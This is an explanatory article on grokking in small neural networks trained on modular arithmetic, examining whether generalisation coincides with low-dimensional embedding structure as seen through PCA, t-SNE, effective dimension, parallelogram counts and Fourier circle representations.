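# Does generalisation coincide with low-dimensional structure in learned embeddings, and can PCA and t-SNE detect it?

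## What are embeddings, delayed generalisation and low-dimensional structure?

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but does no better than chance on other examples of the same task until much later, when it becomes accurate on those too. Researchers study it mostly on small arithmetic puzzles, in which the network learns a vector, called an embedding, for each number. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) reported in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that the late gain in accuracy coincides with these vectors forming a circle when plotted with PCA, a standard method for reducing the number of dimensions in data. "Low-dimensional" has three meanings, so a test of this claim must specify which one it uses.

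### Symbols and their vectors

A neural network computes with vectors (lists of numbers), so it first replaces each input symbol with a vector. The embedding matrix holds these vectors, one row per symbol. In the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained, this matrix has 53 rows and 256 columns. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights (adjustable numbers).

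This research often uses two kinds of network, multilayer perceptrons and transformers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, and a small MLP then transforms the result.

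Some MLPs have no separate embedding matrix. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes one that learns addition with 97 symbols. Each symbol enters as a "one-hot" vector, which has 97 entries, all zero except a single 1. Multiplying a weight matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix, so the columns of the first layer's weight matrix act as embeddings.

Hidden activations, unlike embeddings, are vectors that the inner layers compute for each input. With 53 symbols there are 53 embeddings but 53 × 53 = 2,809 ordered pairs to add, and each pair has its own activations in every layer. A drop in the dimension of the activations therefore does not show that the dimension of the embeddings has dropped.

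### The puzzle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. With *p* = 5, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The whole task fits in a table:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

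The experimenter splits the cells at random into a training set and a test set, which many papers call the "validation set". The network trains only on the training set, and the experimenter uses the test set to check whether it can fill in cells it never trained on. Generalisation means high accuracy on the test set.

A person filling in the blanks would use the fact that 3 comes after 2, but the network can't. In *Grokking*, the paper that introduced the phenomenon, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave every number its own abstract symbol with no internal structure. The symbols carry so little information that even the operation can be ambiguous. For example, modulo 5, the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents modulo 4, so 2 × 4 = 3 becomes 1 + 2 = 3. Renaming each number by its exponent therefore turns the multiplication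 table modulo 5, without the zero, into the addition table modulo 4. Power and colleagues point out that a network cannot distinguish the two tasks. If a trained network's embeddings do line up in numerical order, the network must have extracted that order from the equations.

### Delayed generalisation

The best-known grokking curve comes from division modulo 97, where *x*/*y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. For example, 3/2 is 4 modulo 5, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. With 97 possible values of *x* and 96 of *y*, there are 9,312 equations, and Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of them. Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps (updates of the weights). Test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. The test loss, a penalty that grows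 when the network gives the right answer a low probability, rose from step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

That run is deliberately extreme. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay, a training rule that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. When they compared training methods on a different table (composing permutations of five objects), the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay than with most of the alternatives. The delay also depends heavily on the share of the table used for training. Near 25 to 30% of the permutation table, removing one more percentage point of data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise more or less together.

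Later runs show that the delay can be much shorter. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97 with weight decay. It passed 99% training accuracy in under 1,000 steps and 99% test accuracy after about 79,000. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained on 40% of the addition equations with weight decay set to 1, and their runs passed 99% test accuracy after 3,398 steps on average. Doubling the weight decay cut the average to 1,528 steps, which they call early generalisation rather than grokking.

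Whether a run counts as grokking therefore depends on a convention. Liu and colleagues use the term when test accuracy passes 90% at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy does. The grokking step is the first step at which test accuracy passes such a threshold, so it changes with the threshold. This affects any claim that two events in training coincide. A lag of 2,000 steps would be invisible in a plot of the million-step run, but in the runs of Wang and colleagues it would be more than half of the time to generalisation.

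Researchers still disagree about why the delay happens. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews several accounts, including a late change in the network's internal features and competition between a dense early circuit and a sparse one that generalises, and concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

### How PCA flattens a set of points

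Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) traces the method back to Pearson and Hotelling, and *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) derives its short procedure from scratch. For example, the points (6, 2, 3), (1, 5, 7), (−4, 2, 3) and (1, −1, −1) lie on a tilted circle of radius 5 in three-dimensional space. Because of the tilt, plotting any two of the three coordinates turns the circle into an ellipse or a line.

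1. Centre the points. Their average is (1, 2, 3). Subtracting it leaves (5, 0, 0), (0, 3, 4), (−5, 0, 0) and (0, −3, −4).
2. Form the covariance matrix *C*. For each pair of coordinates, multiply the two centred values point by point and average the products. The rows of *C* come out as (12.5, 0, 0), (0, 4.5, 6) and (0, 6, 8).
3. Find the eigenvectors of *C*, i.e. the directions *v* that *C* only stretches, so that *Cv* = λ*v*. They are (1, 0, 0) with λ = 12.5, (0, 0.6, 0.8) with λ = 12.5, and (0, −0.8, 0.6) with λ = 0.
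4. Project. The dot products of each centred point with the first two eigenvectors are its new coordinates: (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (0, −5).

The circle reappears, flat and undistorted. The eigenvectors recover it because the variance of the points along a direction *v* of length 1 is *v*ᵀ*Cv*. This variance is largest when *v* is the eigenvector with the largest λ, and it then equals λ. Each later eigenvector, in order of decreasing λ, gives the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

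Dividing each λ by the sum of all the λs gives the explained-variance ratios, here 50%, 50% and 0%. Because the first two are equal, any other perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane would work equally well, so the plot could have come out rotated. It could always come out mirrored too, since an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

For an embedding matrix the procedure is the same, with 53 points in 256 dimensions instead of four in three. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) notes that *N* points always fit into a flat space of *N* − 1 dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three on a plane. Fifty-three embeddings can thus vary in at most 52 directions, even when they are pure noise, so a "low" dimension should be compared with 52 rather than 256.

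t-SNE, a method by van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, instead converts distances into probabilities that one point would pick another as its neighbour, and then shifts points around on a flat map until the map's probabilities match the original ones as well as possible. It puts most weight on keeping close neighbours close, whereas PCA mainly keeps dissimilar points far apart.

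### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

In the strictest linear sense, a set of points is low-dimensional if only a few directions have any variance. The four points above have two such directions, but small changes can increase this count. Raising the first and third points 0.1 above the plane of the circle and lowering the other two by the same amount adds a third direction, which holds only 0.04% of the total variance. Trained weights nearly always contain small irregularities like this.

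Most papers therefore use a looser sense, in which a few directions hold most of the variance. The cut-off for "most" is a choice, and it can change whether an embedding counts as low-dimensional. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, if subjective, cut-off. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) lists 80, 90, 95 and 99% as typical.

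The remaining sense of low-dimensional structure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. A person on a Ferris wheel moves up, down and sideways, but the angle of the wheel alone gives their position exactly. Their circular path therefore has intrinsic dimension one, although it spans two linear directions. Shlens uses this example to show where PCA fails, since it returns two directions instead of the angle. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, gives the general rule that for data on a curved surface with *m* coordinates, PCA typically gives a dimension of at least *m* + 1.

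The gap can be much larger than one. *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics* contrasts a flat ring, which needs one sine and one cosine, with rings that wind through many dimensions. A winding ring for 53 symbols can be built by giving symbol *k* the angle θ = 2π*k*/53 and the coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on. Each frequency adds two directions with as much variance as the earlier ones. With 26 frequencies, the ring fills all 52 available directions evenly, but a single angle still locates every point.

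| Arrangement | Directions with any variance | Directions needed for 95% of the variance | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The four points on the tilted circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same four points with the 0.1 ripple | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 53 points on a ring with 26 frequencies | 52 | 50 | 1 |

The last column also has a problem as a measure of dimension, because a finite set of points does not determine the curve it came from. In the 26-frequency ring, all the points are the same distance from one another, so the order of the symbols cannot be recovered from the distances, and a different curve could pass through the same points in any other order. Binnie and colleagues make the general point that a one-dimensional curve can always be drawn through every point of a dataset, so a dataset by itself has no intrinsic dimension. Only the source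 of the points has one, and an estimate of it improves as more points arrive from that source. The embeddings have only 53 rows, so their estimate cannot be improved this way.

A claim of structure therefore needs a comparison with a stated unstructured case that would have given a different result. The four points on the tilted circle are also the corners of a square, and no analysis of those four points alone can distinguish the two shapes. For an embedding matrix, the comparison can be a random matrix of the same size, or the learned matrix with each column shuffled separately, which keeps the variance of every column but destroys the relations between columns. Neither comparison tests the order of the symbols. If the 53 symbols were placed around a perfect circle in random order, PCA would give the same variances and the same ring as if they were in arithmetical order, and only the labels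 on the points would differ.

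## Where does the claim come from?

The evidence for the claim takes up about two pages of a paper that Liu and colleagues first posted in May 2022. Most of the paper studies a toy model that adds two embeddings and decodes the sum. Section 4.2 applies the idea to a transformer, and an appendix adds two tests of the transformer's embeddings.

The strength of the claim varies within the paper. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues write that generalisation "originates from" structured representations, which is a causal claim. In the caption under the circle, they write only that generalisation "coincides" with structure. They are more careful still in Section 4.2, where they describe the measured entropy as consistent with a conjecture.

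### The transformer experiment

The network was a decoder-only transformer, the kind that language models use, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It received the 256-dimensional embeddings of two numbers from 0 to 52, with no symbols for "plus" or "equals". A final linear layer turned the outputs at both positions, joined end to end, into a score for each possible answer.

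Liu and colleagues call everything after the embeddings the decoder. When they trained the embeddings and the decoder with the same settings, the network grokked. Adding weight decay to the decoder made it generalise much earlier. So did dropout, which switches off random units during training. With enough dropout, the network generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. Unlike Power and colleagues, they put no weight decay on the embeddings, which matters for their claim about initialisation.

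The best-known figure shows the first two principal components of the embeddings at three moments:

| Iterations | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | PCA plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | No visible structure |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | No visible structure |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Circle |

These snapshots don't show when the circle formed, because the last two are 19,000 iterations apart. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public record of two training runs, a one-layer transformer trained on half of the modulo-53 table passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 93 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637, but the run continued to epoch 20,000. A plot from the end of such a run could show a circle that formed long after the network had generalised. Liu and colleagues write that the circle appears quickly at generalisation time, so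 they presumably looked at more than three moments, but they don't give the step at which it appears or a measure of how circular the plot is.

There is less evidence from t-SNE. They report that t-SNE, like PCA, revealed no structure while the network was memorising, but they did not publish the plots or report what t-SNE showed after generalisation. If t-SNE would have missed the circle then too, its failure to find one earlier is not evidence that the circle was absent.

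### The entropy curve

A picture of one run could be a fluke, so Liu and colleagues also tracked a number over 100 random seeds (runs with different random starting points). They took the explained-variance ratios σ₁, σ₂, … of the embeddings and computed the entropy

*S* = −Σ σᵢ log σᵢ

They then plotted the effective dimension, *e*^*S*. A perfect circle has an effective dimension of 2 because its variance is split evenly between two directions.

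They found that the entropy rises until generalisation and falls drastically afterwards. So only the turning point coincides with generalisation, and the low values come later. By this measure, the embeddings are near their highest dimensionality when the network starts to answer unseen sums correctly. Other researchers have since timed the fall more precisely.

The rise is probably small. A standard approximation for large random matrices gives a random 53 × 256 matrix an effective dimension of 52 × *e*^(−52/512), or about 47. This is below the maximum of 52 because chance makes some directions vary more than others. If Liu and colleagues' embeddings started as ordinary random noise, their effective dimension could therefore climb by only about five before generalisation. The same formula gives 72 for 113 embeddings in 128 dimensions, and Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric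 Constraints in Grokking*, measured a starting value near 72 in that case. One of their two configurations went on to generalise without any fall in effective dimension.

The fall is larger, but the effective dimension stayed at roughly 30 or higher, far above 2, since the ticks on the published plot's vertical axis run from 30 to 55. A circle can still stand out in a PCA plot when the effective dimension is that high. For example, if a circle held 36% of the variance and the rest was spread evenly across the other 50 directions, the effective dimension would be about 30. So "low-dimensional" here means that a few directions became much more prominent, while most of the variance may have remained outside the circle.

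Liu and colleagues do not explain in the caption how they combined the 100 runs. If they averaged them step by step, without aligning them at each run's grokking step, differences in when the runs grokked would blur the turning point.

They interpret this as the decoder coming to rely on the low-dimensional structure and in effect "pruning" the rest of the embedding space. The entropy curve is compatible with this, but also with another explanation. Entropy depends only on shares of the variance, so it falls whether the unused directions shrink or stay the same while the circle grows. With no weight decay on the embeddings, growth is at least as natural an explanation. Plotting the variance inside and outside the circle separately would distinguish the two.

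### What an empty plot leaves open

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the claim's main weakness. It is hard to show that generalisation occurs *only* when structure exists, because no dimensionality reduction method is certain to find structure. Although a circle in a PCA plot is good evidence of a circle in the embeddings, a plot with no visible structure is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the structure may lie in directions that the plot leaves out.

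Kitouni, a co-author, notes in *Some thoughts on Grokking* that a network can generalise without a perfect ordering in its first two principal components, because the circle can be spread over many components at different frequencies. A circle of frequency *k* places the number *t* at the angle 2π*kt*/*p*. At frequency 1 the numbers go round once in order. At frequency 2 they go round twice, so the plot looks like two circles on top of each other, and only components beyond the first two separate them.

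The appendix to the 2022 paper contains a test that makes the problem more serious. It works as follows:

1. Train the network to the end and find the first *n* principal components of its final embeddings.
2. Go back to an earlier point in training and project the embeddings from that point onto these *n* directions, which discards everything else.
3. Run the rest of the network with the reduced embeddings and measure its accuracy.
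4. Repeat the test with the first *n* principal components of the embeddings at that earlier point.

Liu and colleagues did this with 10, 6, 5 and 2 components. They report that the first few final components are enough for 99% accuracy, and that the final components consistently do better than the current ones across seeds.

The first result is evidence that the solution uses few directions, because it tests what the network can do with those directions alone instead of just plotting them. The solution probably needs more than one circle, though. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept only selected circles in the embeddings of a small MLP that adds modulo *p*. The network could not do the task with one circle, and its loss was still considerable with two. With three circles, which span six directions, the loss was close to zero.

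The second result is a reason not to read much into the empty plot at 1,000 iterations. During training, the directions that a PCA plot displays were not the ones that best supported correct answers, so useful structure could have been forming in directions the plot did not show. However, the test needs the final axes, which are not available while the network is still memorising.

Liu and colleagues also report results only for keeping the first few components, not for removing them and keeping the others. If the solution depends on the first few components, removing them should destroy the test accuracy.

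### Was the circle there from the start?

Most surprisingly, when Liu and colleagues projected the initial, random embeddings onto the first two principal components of the final ones, much of the final structure was already visible. They compare this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains a small part, the "winning ticket", that would succeed if trained alone. In their version, the winning tickets are directions in the embedding space.

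Kitouni later published an animation of the same effect for addition modulo 59 (although section 4.2 gives 53). The circle appears very early, except for the order of close neighbours, and is cleaner in networks with wider embeddings. Kitouni suggests that the network picks a good representation at initialisation and then prunes the noise.

However, some resemblance would appear even if the network had picked nothing. Without weight decay, each number's final embedding is its initial embedding plus the sum of its updates. PCA builds each axis as a weighted sum of the final embeddings, with each number's weight proportional to its coordinate on that axis in the final plot. The initial vector of a number at the far right of the circle therefore enters the horizontal axis with a large positive weight, and tends to land on the right when projected back onto that axis. The other 52 initial vectors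 add noise, but random vectors in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the noise is too small to hide the effect.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the updates are unrelated to the initial vectors, and that they contribute *r* times as much to the length of the axis. For *p* numbers in *d* dimensions, the correlation between the initial and final coordinates along the axis is then about

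√[(*d*/*p*) / (*d*/*p* + 1 + *r*²)]

With *d* = 256, *p* = 53 and *r* = 2, this is 0.70, enough for a rough circle. With *d* = 1,024 and the same *r*, it rises to 0.89. Wider embeddings should therefore give a cleaner initial circle even when the starting weights had no influence on what the network learned.

A simple null model for this claim would add a circle in a randomly chosen plane to a random matrix, run PCA on the sum, and project the original random matrix onto the resulting axes. A clearer circle from real initial embeddings would support the lottery-ticket reading. Liu and colleagues show the initial embeddings on their own principal components for comparison, but that plot doesn't control for the overlap.

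The existence of a circle somewhere in the initial embeddings doesn't help either. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, point out that when there are at least as many dimensions as symbols, some linear projection turns random embeddings into a perfect circle. For each of the projection's two coordinates, there are 53 equations, one per symbol, and 256 unknowns. The same argument works for a circle with the numbers in scrambled order, or for any other shape.

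Even so, the initial weights do seem to matter, and Ding and colleagues have much better evidence for it. They measured how strongly each frequency was present in 10 sets of random initial embeddings for their MLP. They then trained the network 50 times from each set, varying the other initial weights and the training set. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived training (a correlation of 0.85). When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. The overlap between initial and final embeddings cannot explain this result, because changing a frequency's initial strength changed how often it survived.

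*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simpler, two-layer network, frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner is the one with the best combination of a large initial magnitude and well-aligned phases (the offsets of the waves in the neuron's input and output weights), and its lead grows exponentially. This supports a modest version of the lottery-ticket idea, in which the random initial weights bias which circles form. It doesn't show that the transformer's embeddings contained a nearly finished circle before training.

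### How far the 2022 evidence goes

The claims in section 4.2 and the appendix differ a good deal in how well the experiment supports them:

| Claim | Status after the 2022 experiment | Most useful further measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer that has generalised can have a circle in its first two principal components | Established by example | The share of runs in which this happens |
| Effective dimension falls after generalisation | Established for this setup, over 100 seeds | The lag in each run, for a stated accuracy threshold |
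| A few directions are enough for the solution | Established by projection | Accuracy with those directions removed |
| A memorising network has no structure in its embeddings | Conjecture | A search that includes directions with little variance |
| Generalisation occurs only when structure exists | Conjecture | Attempts to make a network generalise without it |
| Part of the circle exists before training | Observed, but expected to some degree by chance | Comparison with a planted circle |

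## Why would structured embeddings help a network generalise?

The transformer experiment found a circle and high test accuracy in the same network, which doesn't explain why one should help the other. The explanation that Liu and colleagues offer comes from their toy model, which learns ordinary addition, without remainders. Its decoder, a small MLP, receives the sum of the two embeddings:

answer = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

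Here Eᵢ is the embedding of the number *i*. The target for each answer is a fixed random vector or a one-hot vector, so the targets don't encode that 14 is close to 15. Each pair counts once because *i* + *j* equals *j* + *i*, so the numbers 0 to 9 give 55 samples.

### How an answer carries over to an unseen sum

Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9, and the network has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8. If the embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and must give the same output. The network therefore gets 5 + 9 right without training on it.

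Liu and colleagues call (*i*, *j*, *m*, *n*) a parallelogram if Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ, up to a small tolerance. Rearranging gives Eᵢ − Eₘ = Eₙ − Eⱼ, so two opposite sides have the same length and direction. This definition includes cases where all four points lie on a line.

Training can create parallelograms. If the training set contains both 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, a network that fits it perfectly gives the same output for both. If the decoder is also injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs, its inputs for the two sums must be equal, so E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃. The rest of the theory depends on the assumption that the decoder is injective.

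### A few sums can fix every number on a line

These relations combine to give new ones. Liu and colleagues work through the case of the numbers 0 to 5, which has 21 samples and 13 possible parallelograms:

| Training sums added | Relations | Consequence | Parallelograms so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 | E₃ − E₀ = E₄ − E₁ = E₅ − E₂ | The points 3, 4, 5 are a shifted copy of 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
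| 0 + 2, 1 + 1 | E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ | 1 is midway between 0 and 2, so 4 is midway between 3 and 5 | 7 |
| 2 + 4, 3 + 3 | E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃ | 3 is midway between 2 and 4, so all six points are evenly spaced on a line | 13 |

The embeddings end up in the form Eₖ = *u* + *kd*. Only the starting point *u* and the step *d* remain free.

The paper's count of eight training samples includes 2 + 4 twice, so seven are enough. Six would also be enough if they were the three ways to make 4 and the three ways to make 5. Subtracting Eᵢ + E₄₋ᵢ from Eᵢ + E₅₋ᵢ gives the same step between every pair of neighbouring embeddings.

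However, a perfect line does not guarantee perfect accuracy. The seven sums in the table have only the answers 2, 4 and 6, so the decoder has not been trained on the target for any other answer, such as 5. The only unseen sum that the network can get right is 2 + 2, for a total of 8 out of 21. To get all 21 right this way, it would need at least 15 training samples, one for each of the 11 possible answers and four more for the independent relations that fix the line.

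### Predicting accuracy from the embeddings

The representation quality index (RQI) is the number of parallelograms in the embeddings divided by the maximum possible number. In the example, it rises from 3/13 to 7/13 to 1. Random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0.

Liu and colleagues predict accuracy by counting the training samples and every held-out sample that forms a parallelogram with one of them, then dividing by the size of the whole table. They tested the prediction on networks with the numbers 0 to 9 and one-dimensional embeddings, over a range of training fractions and random seeds. Predicted and measured accuracy agreed well in their scatter plot, but they don't give a correlation or an average error.

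Part of this agreement is automatic, because both accuracies cover the whole table, including the training samples, which a fitted network gets right. If 80% of the table is in the training set, neither figure can fall below 80%. The real test is how far accuracy rises above that floor. The prediction also uses the embeddings from the end of training, so it can account for which unseen sums a network gets right, but it can't show whether the structure formed before the network generalised.

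Trained networks usually formed far fewer parallelograms than their training data implied, partly because of how fast the decoder learned. In tests with four numbers, networks formed fewer parallelograms when the decoder learned ten times as fast as the embeddings than when it learned a tenth as fast.

### How fast the line forms

To model the movement of the embeddings, Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with an "effective loss" that leaves out the decoder:

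ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²) / Z, with Z = Σ|Eₖ|²

The average runs over all pairs of training samples with the same answer. Each term acts like a spring that pulls two sums of embeddings together. Dividing by Z removes any benefit from shrinking all the embeddings at once. Under this loss, Z and the average embedding stay constant during training, so the points can't all collapse into one.

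With Z treated as a constant, the equation of motion is linear:

d*R*/d*t* = −*HR*, with the solution *R*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢe^(−λᵢ*t*)

*R* lists the positions of the embeddings along one coordinate, and the matrix *H* depends on which parallelograms the training data imply. Each eigenvector *v*ᵢ of *H* is a pattern of displacements that starts at size *a*ᵢ and decays at rate λᵢ.

The two smallest eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line preserves every parallelogram. Every other pattern is a departure from the line, and the slowest of these fades at rate λ₃. With learning rate η, it shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 1/(λ₃η) steps, so the third-smallest eigenvalue determines how long the structure takes to form. If λ₃ is also zero, the training data are consistent with some other arrangement, and training does not force the points onto a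 line.

The case of four numbers shows why more data speeds this up. Up to a common factor, λ₃ is 0 when the training set contains only 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Adding 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 raises it to 1.38, and then adding 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 raises it to 2. The last two samples add no new constraint, since their relation follows from the other two relations, but they make the line form about 45% faster.

In both the theory and a real network, the embeddings took about 3/(λ₃η) steps to reach the line, by which time the slowest departure from it should have shrunk to about 5% of its initial size. The theory also correctly predicted that a larger training fraction would reduce the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95, but it did not match the exact numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the theory leaves out the decoder.

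Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, put a simple linear decoder back in. Take two points that should produce the same output. The loss falls if the points move together, but also if the decoder becomes flat between them. If *a* is the decoder's slope, *c* half the distance between the points, and κ and η the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings, then

d*a*/d*t* = −2κ*c*²*a* and d*c*/d*t* = −η*a*²*c*

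The quantity *a*²/(2κ) − *c*²/η therefore stays constant. If it is positive, the points meet. If it is negative, the slope reaches zero first and the points stay apart, an outcome Baek and colleagues identify with memorisation. Learning the embeddings faster therefore favours structure. In their experiments, on tasks such as judging whether two numbers are equal modulo 3, the boundary between generalisation and memorisation followed a fixed ratio of the two learning rates, as this calculation predicts.

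### How much data is enough

For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set determines a unique line. This probability rises sharply when the training set reaches about 40% of the table, or 22 of the 55 samples. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 also changed sharply at about 40%.

Ten samples, only 18% of the addition table, are enough to determine the representation if they are the five ways to make 8 and the five ways to make 9. The critical size of 40% is therefore roughly where a random selection becomes likely to contain enough relations, rather than the least data that can determine the representation, as the paper describes it.

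Arranging the embeddings on a line is not enough for perfect accuracy. The line requires eight independent relations between embeddings, and each relation requires a sample whose answer another sample already covers. Twenty-two samples can then cover at most 14 of the 19 possible answers, which limits accuracy on the whole table to 89%. This matters less in modular addition, where many input pairs share each answer.

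The threshold should also shrink for larger tables, because the number of relations needed grows in proportion to *p* while the table grows with *p*². Similarly, Tian (2025) proves in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* that, for modular addition in a two-layer network, a number of samples proportional to *p* log *p* is enough to preserve the solutions that generalise. The thresholds measured in those networks closely followed this prediction. In practice, the threshold also depends on the network and its training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a transformer adding modulo 113 grokked with 30 to 50% of the table, but did not grok within 40,000 epochs with 10 or 20%.

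A critical fraction is weak evidence for parallelograms in particular, since other theories predict one too. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a network in the early "kernel regime", where its internal features barely change from their random starting values, needs at least a constant fraction of the table to generalise, however large *p* is. Once the network leaves this regime, it can generalise from a fraction that shrinks as *p* grows, given suitable limits on the size of its weights. Their proof also requires the features to change, but doesn't require the embeddings to form any particular shape.

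### Where the argument stops

The assumption of an injective decoder fails for modular addition. If all pairs with the same answer formed parallelograms, each number's embedding would lie a fixed step *d* from the one before. After *p* steps the embeddings would return to the start, so *pd* = 0 and all the embeddings would be identical. A network that adds embeddings can therefore solve the whole modular addition table only if its decoder maps some different inputs to the same output.

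A circle works in this way. When the numbers are in order around a circle of radius 1, the sum of the embeddings of *i* and *j* lies on a line through the centre at angle π(*i* + *j*)/*p*, at a distance of 2|cos(π(*i* − *j*)/*p*)| from the centre. The sums for pairs with the same answer lie on the same line but at different points. Modulo 5, for example, the sum for 0 + 4 is 1.62 from the centre, while the sum for 1 + 3 is 0.62 away on the opposite side. For odd *p*, a perfect circle contains no parallelograms, so its RQI is 0.

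Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found trained networks that use this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call it the pizza algorithm because the decoder divides the plane into slices. Liu and colleagues had already suggested a fix, which was to measure distance by the decoder's output, so that two points in the same slice count as close. But with that definition, one can no longer predict accuracy from the embeddings alone.

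Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, tested both kinds of structure in small networks that add two-dimensional embeddings modulo 17. He trained 100 networks at each of four levels of weight decay. Among those that did not form a circle, he counted how often the nearest neighbour of a pair's sum had a different answer. Test accuracy fell as this count rose, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.64, much as the parallelogram theory would suggest. But wherever circles appeared, they averaged higher accuracy than the other arrangements. At one level of weight decay, 12 circles averaged 65.9% and the other 88 networks 51.6%.

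The toy model also adds the two embeddings by design, whereas a transformer receives them separately and must learn how to combine them. Liu and colleagues point out that any function that ignores the order of its inputs can be written as a decoder applied to a sum of embeddings. This shows that such a solution exists, but not that a trained transformer uses it.

One experiment used a case where order matters, the six ways of rearranging three objects (the permutation group S₃). Each rearrangement's embedding was a 3 × 3 matrix, and the networks multiplied these matrices instead of adding vectors. The predicted accuracy was only a lower bound here. The networks got more answers right than the generalised parallelograms could explain, so they must have had some other way to generalise.

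Liu and colleagues also concede that the RQI can fail when embeddings have many dimensions. If the numbers are evenly spaced along one direction but scattered at random along all the others, almost no parallelograms form and the index is close to 0. The network may still generalise well, because the decoder can learn to ignore the random directions.

The same example shows that structure does not require low dimension, since the scattered directions raise the dimension of the embeddings without harming accuracy. The main toy experiments show that low dimension does not guarantee structure either. Their embeddings were one-dimensional throughout training, whether the network memorised or generalised, and only the order and spacing of the numbers differed. The theory thus ties generalisation to relations among the embeddings. In the ideal case these relations force every embedding onto a line,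 but embeddings can be low-dimensional without satisfying any of them.

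## How low-dimensional are the embeddings of a network that has generalised?

In the best-understood case, a transformer that adds modulo 113, the embeddings form several circles at once, and the network needs about ten directions for the addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed this case in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The transformer had one layer and 128-dimensional embeddings, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs of training with weight decay on 30% of the addition table.

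### Addition by rotation

At frequency *k*, each number *a* corresponds to the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn changes nothing: 100 + 20 = 120 ends at the same angle as 7. The network does this in four stages:

1. The embedding matrix converts *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
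2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these values, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).
4. The output weights add up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

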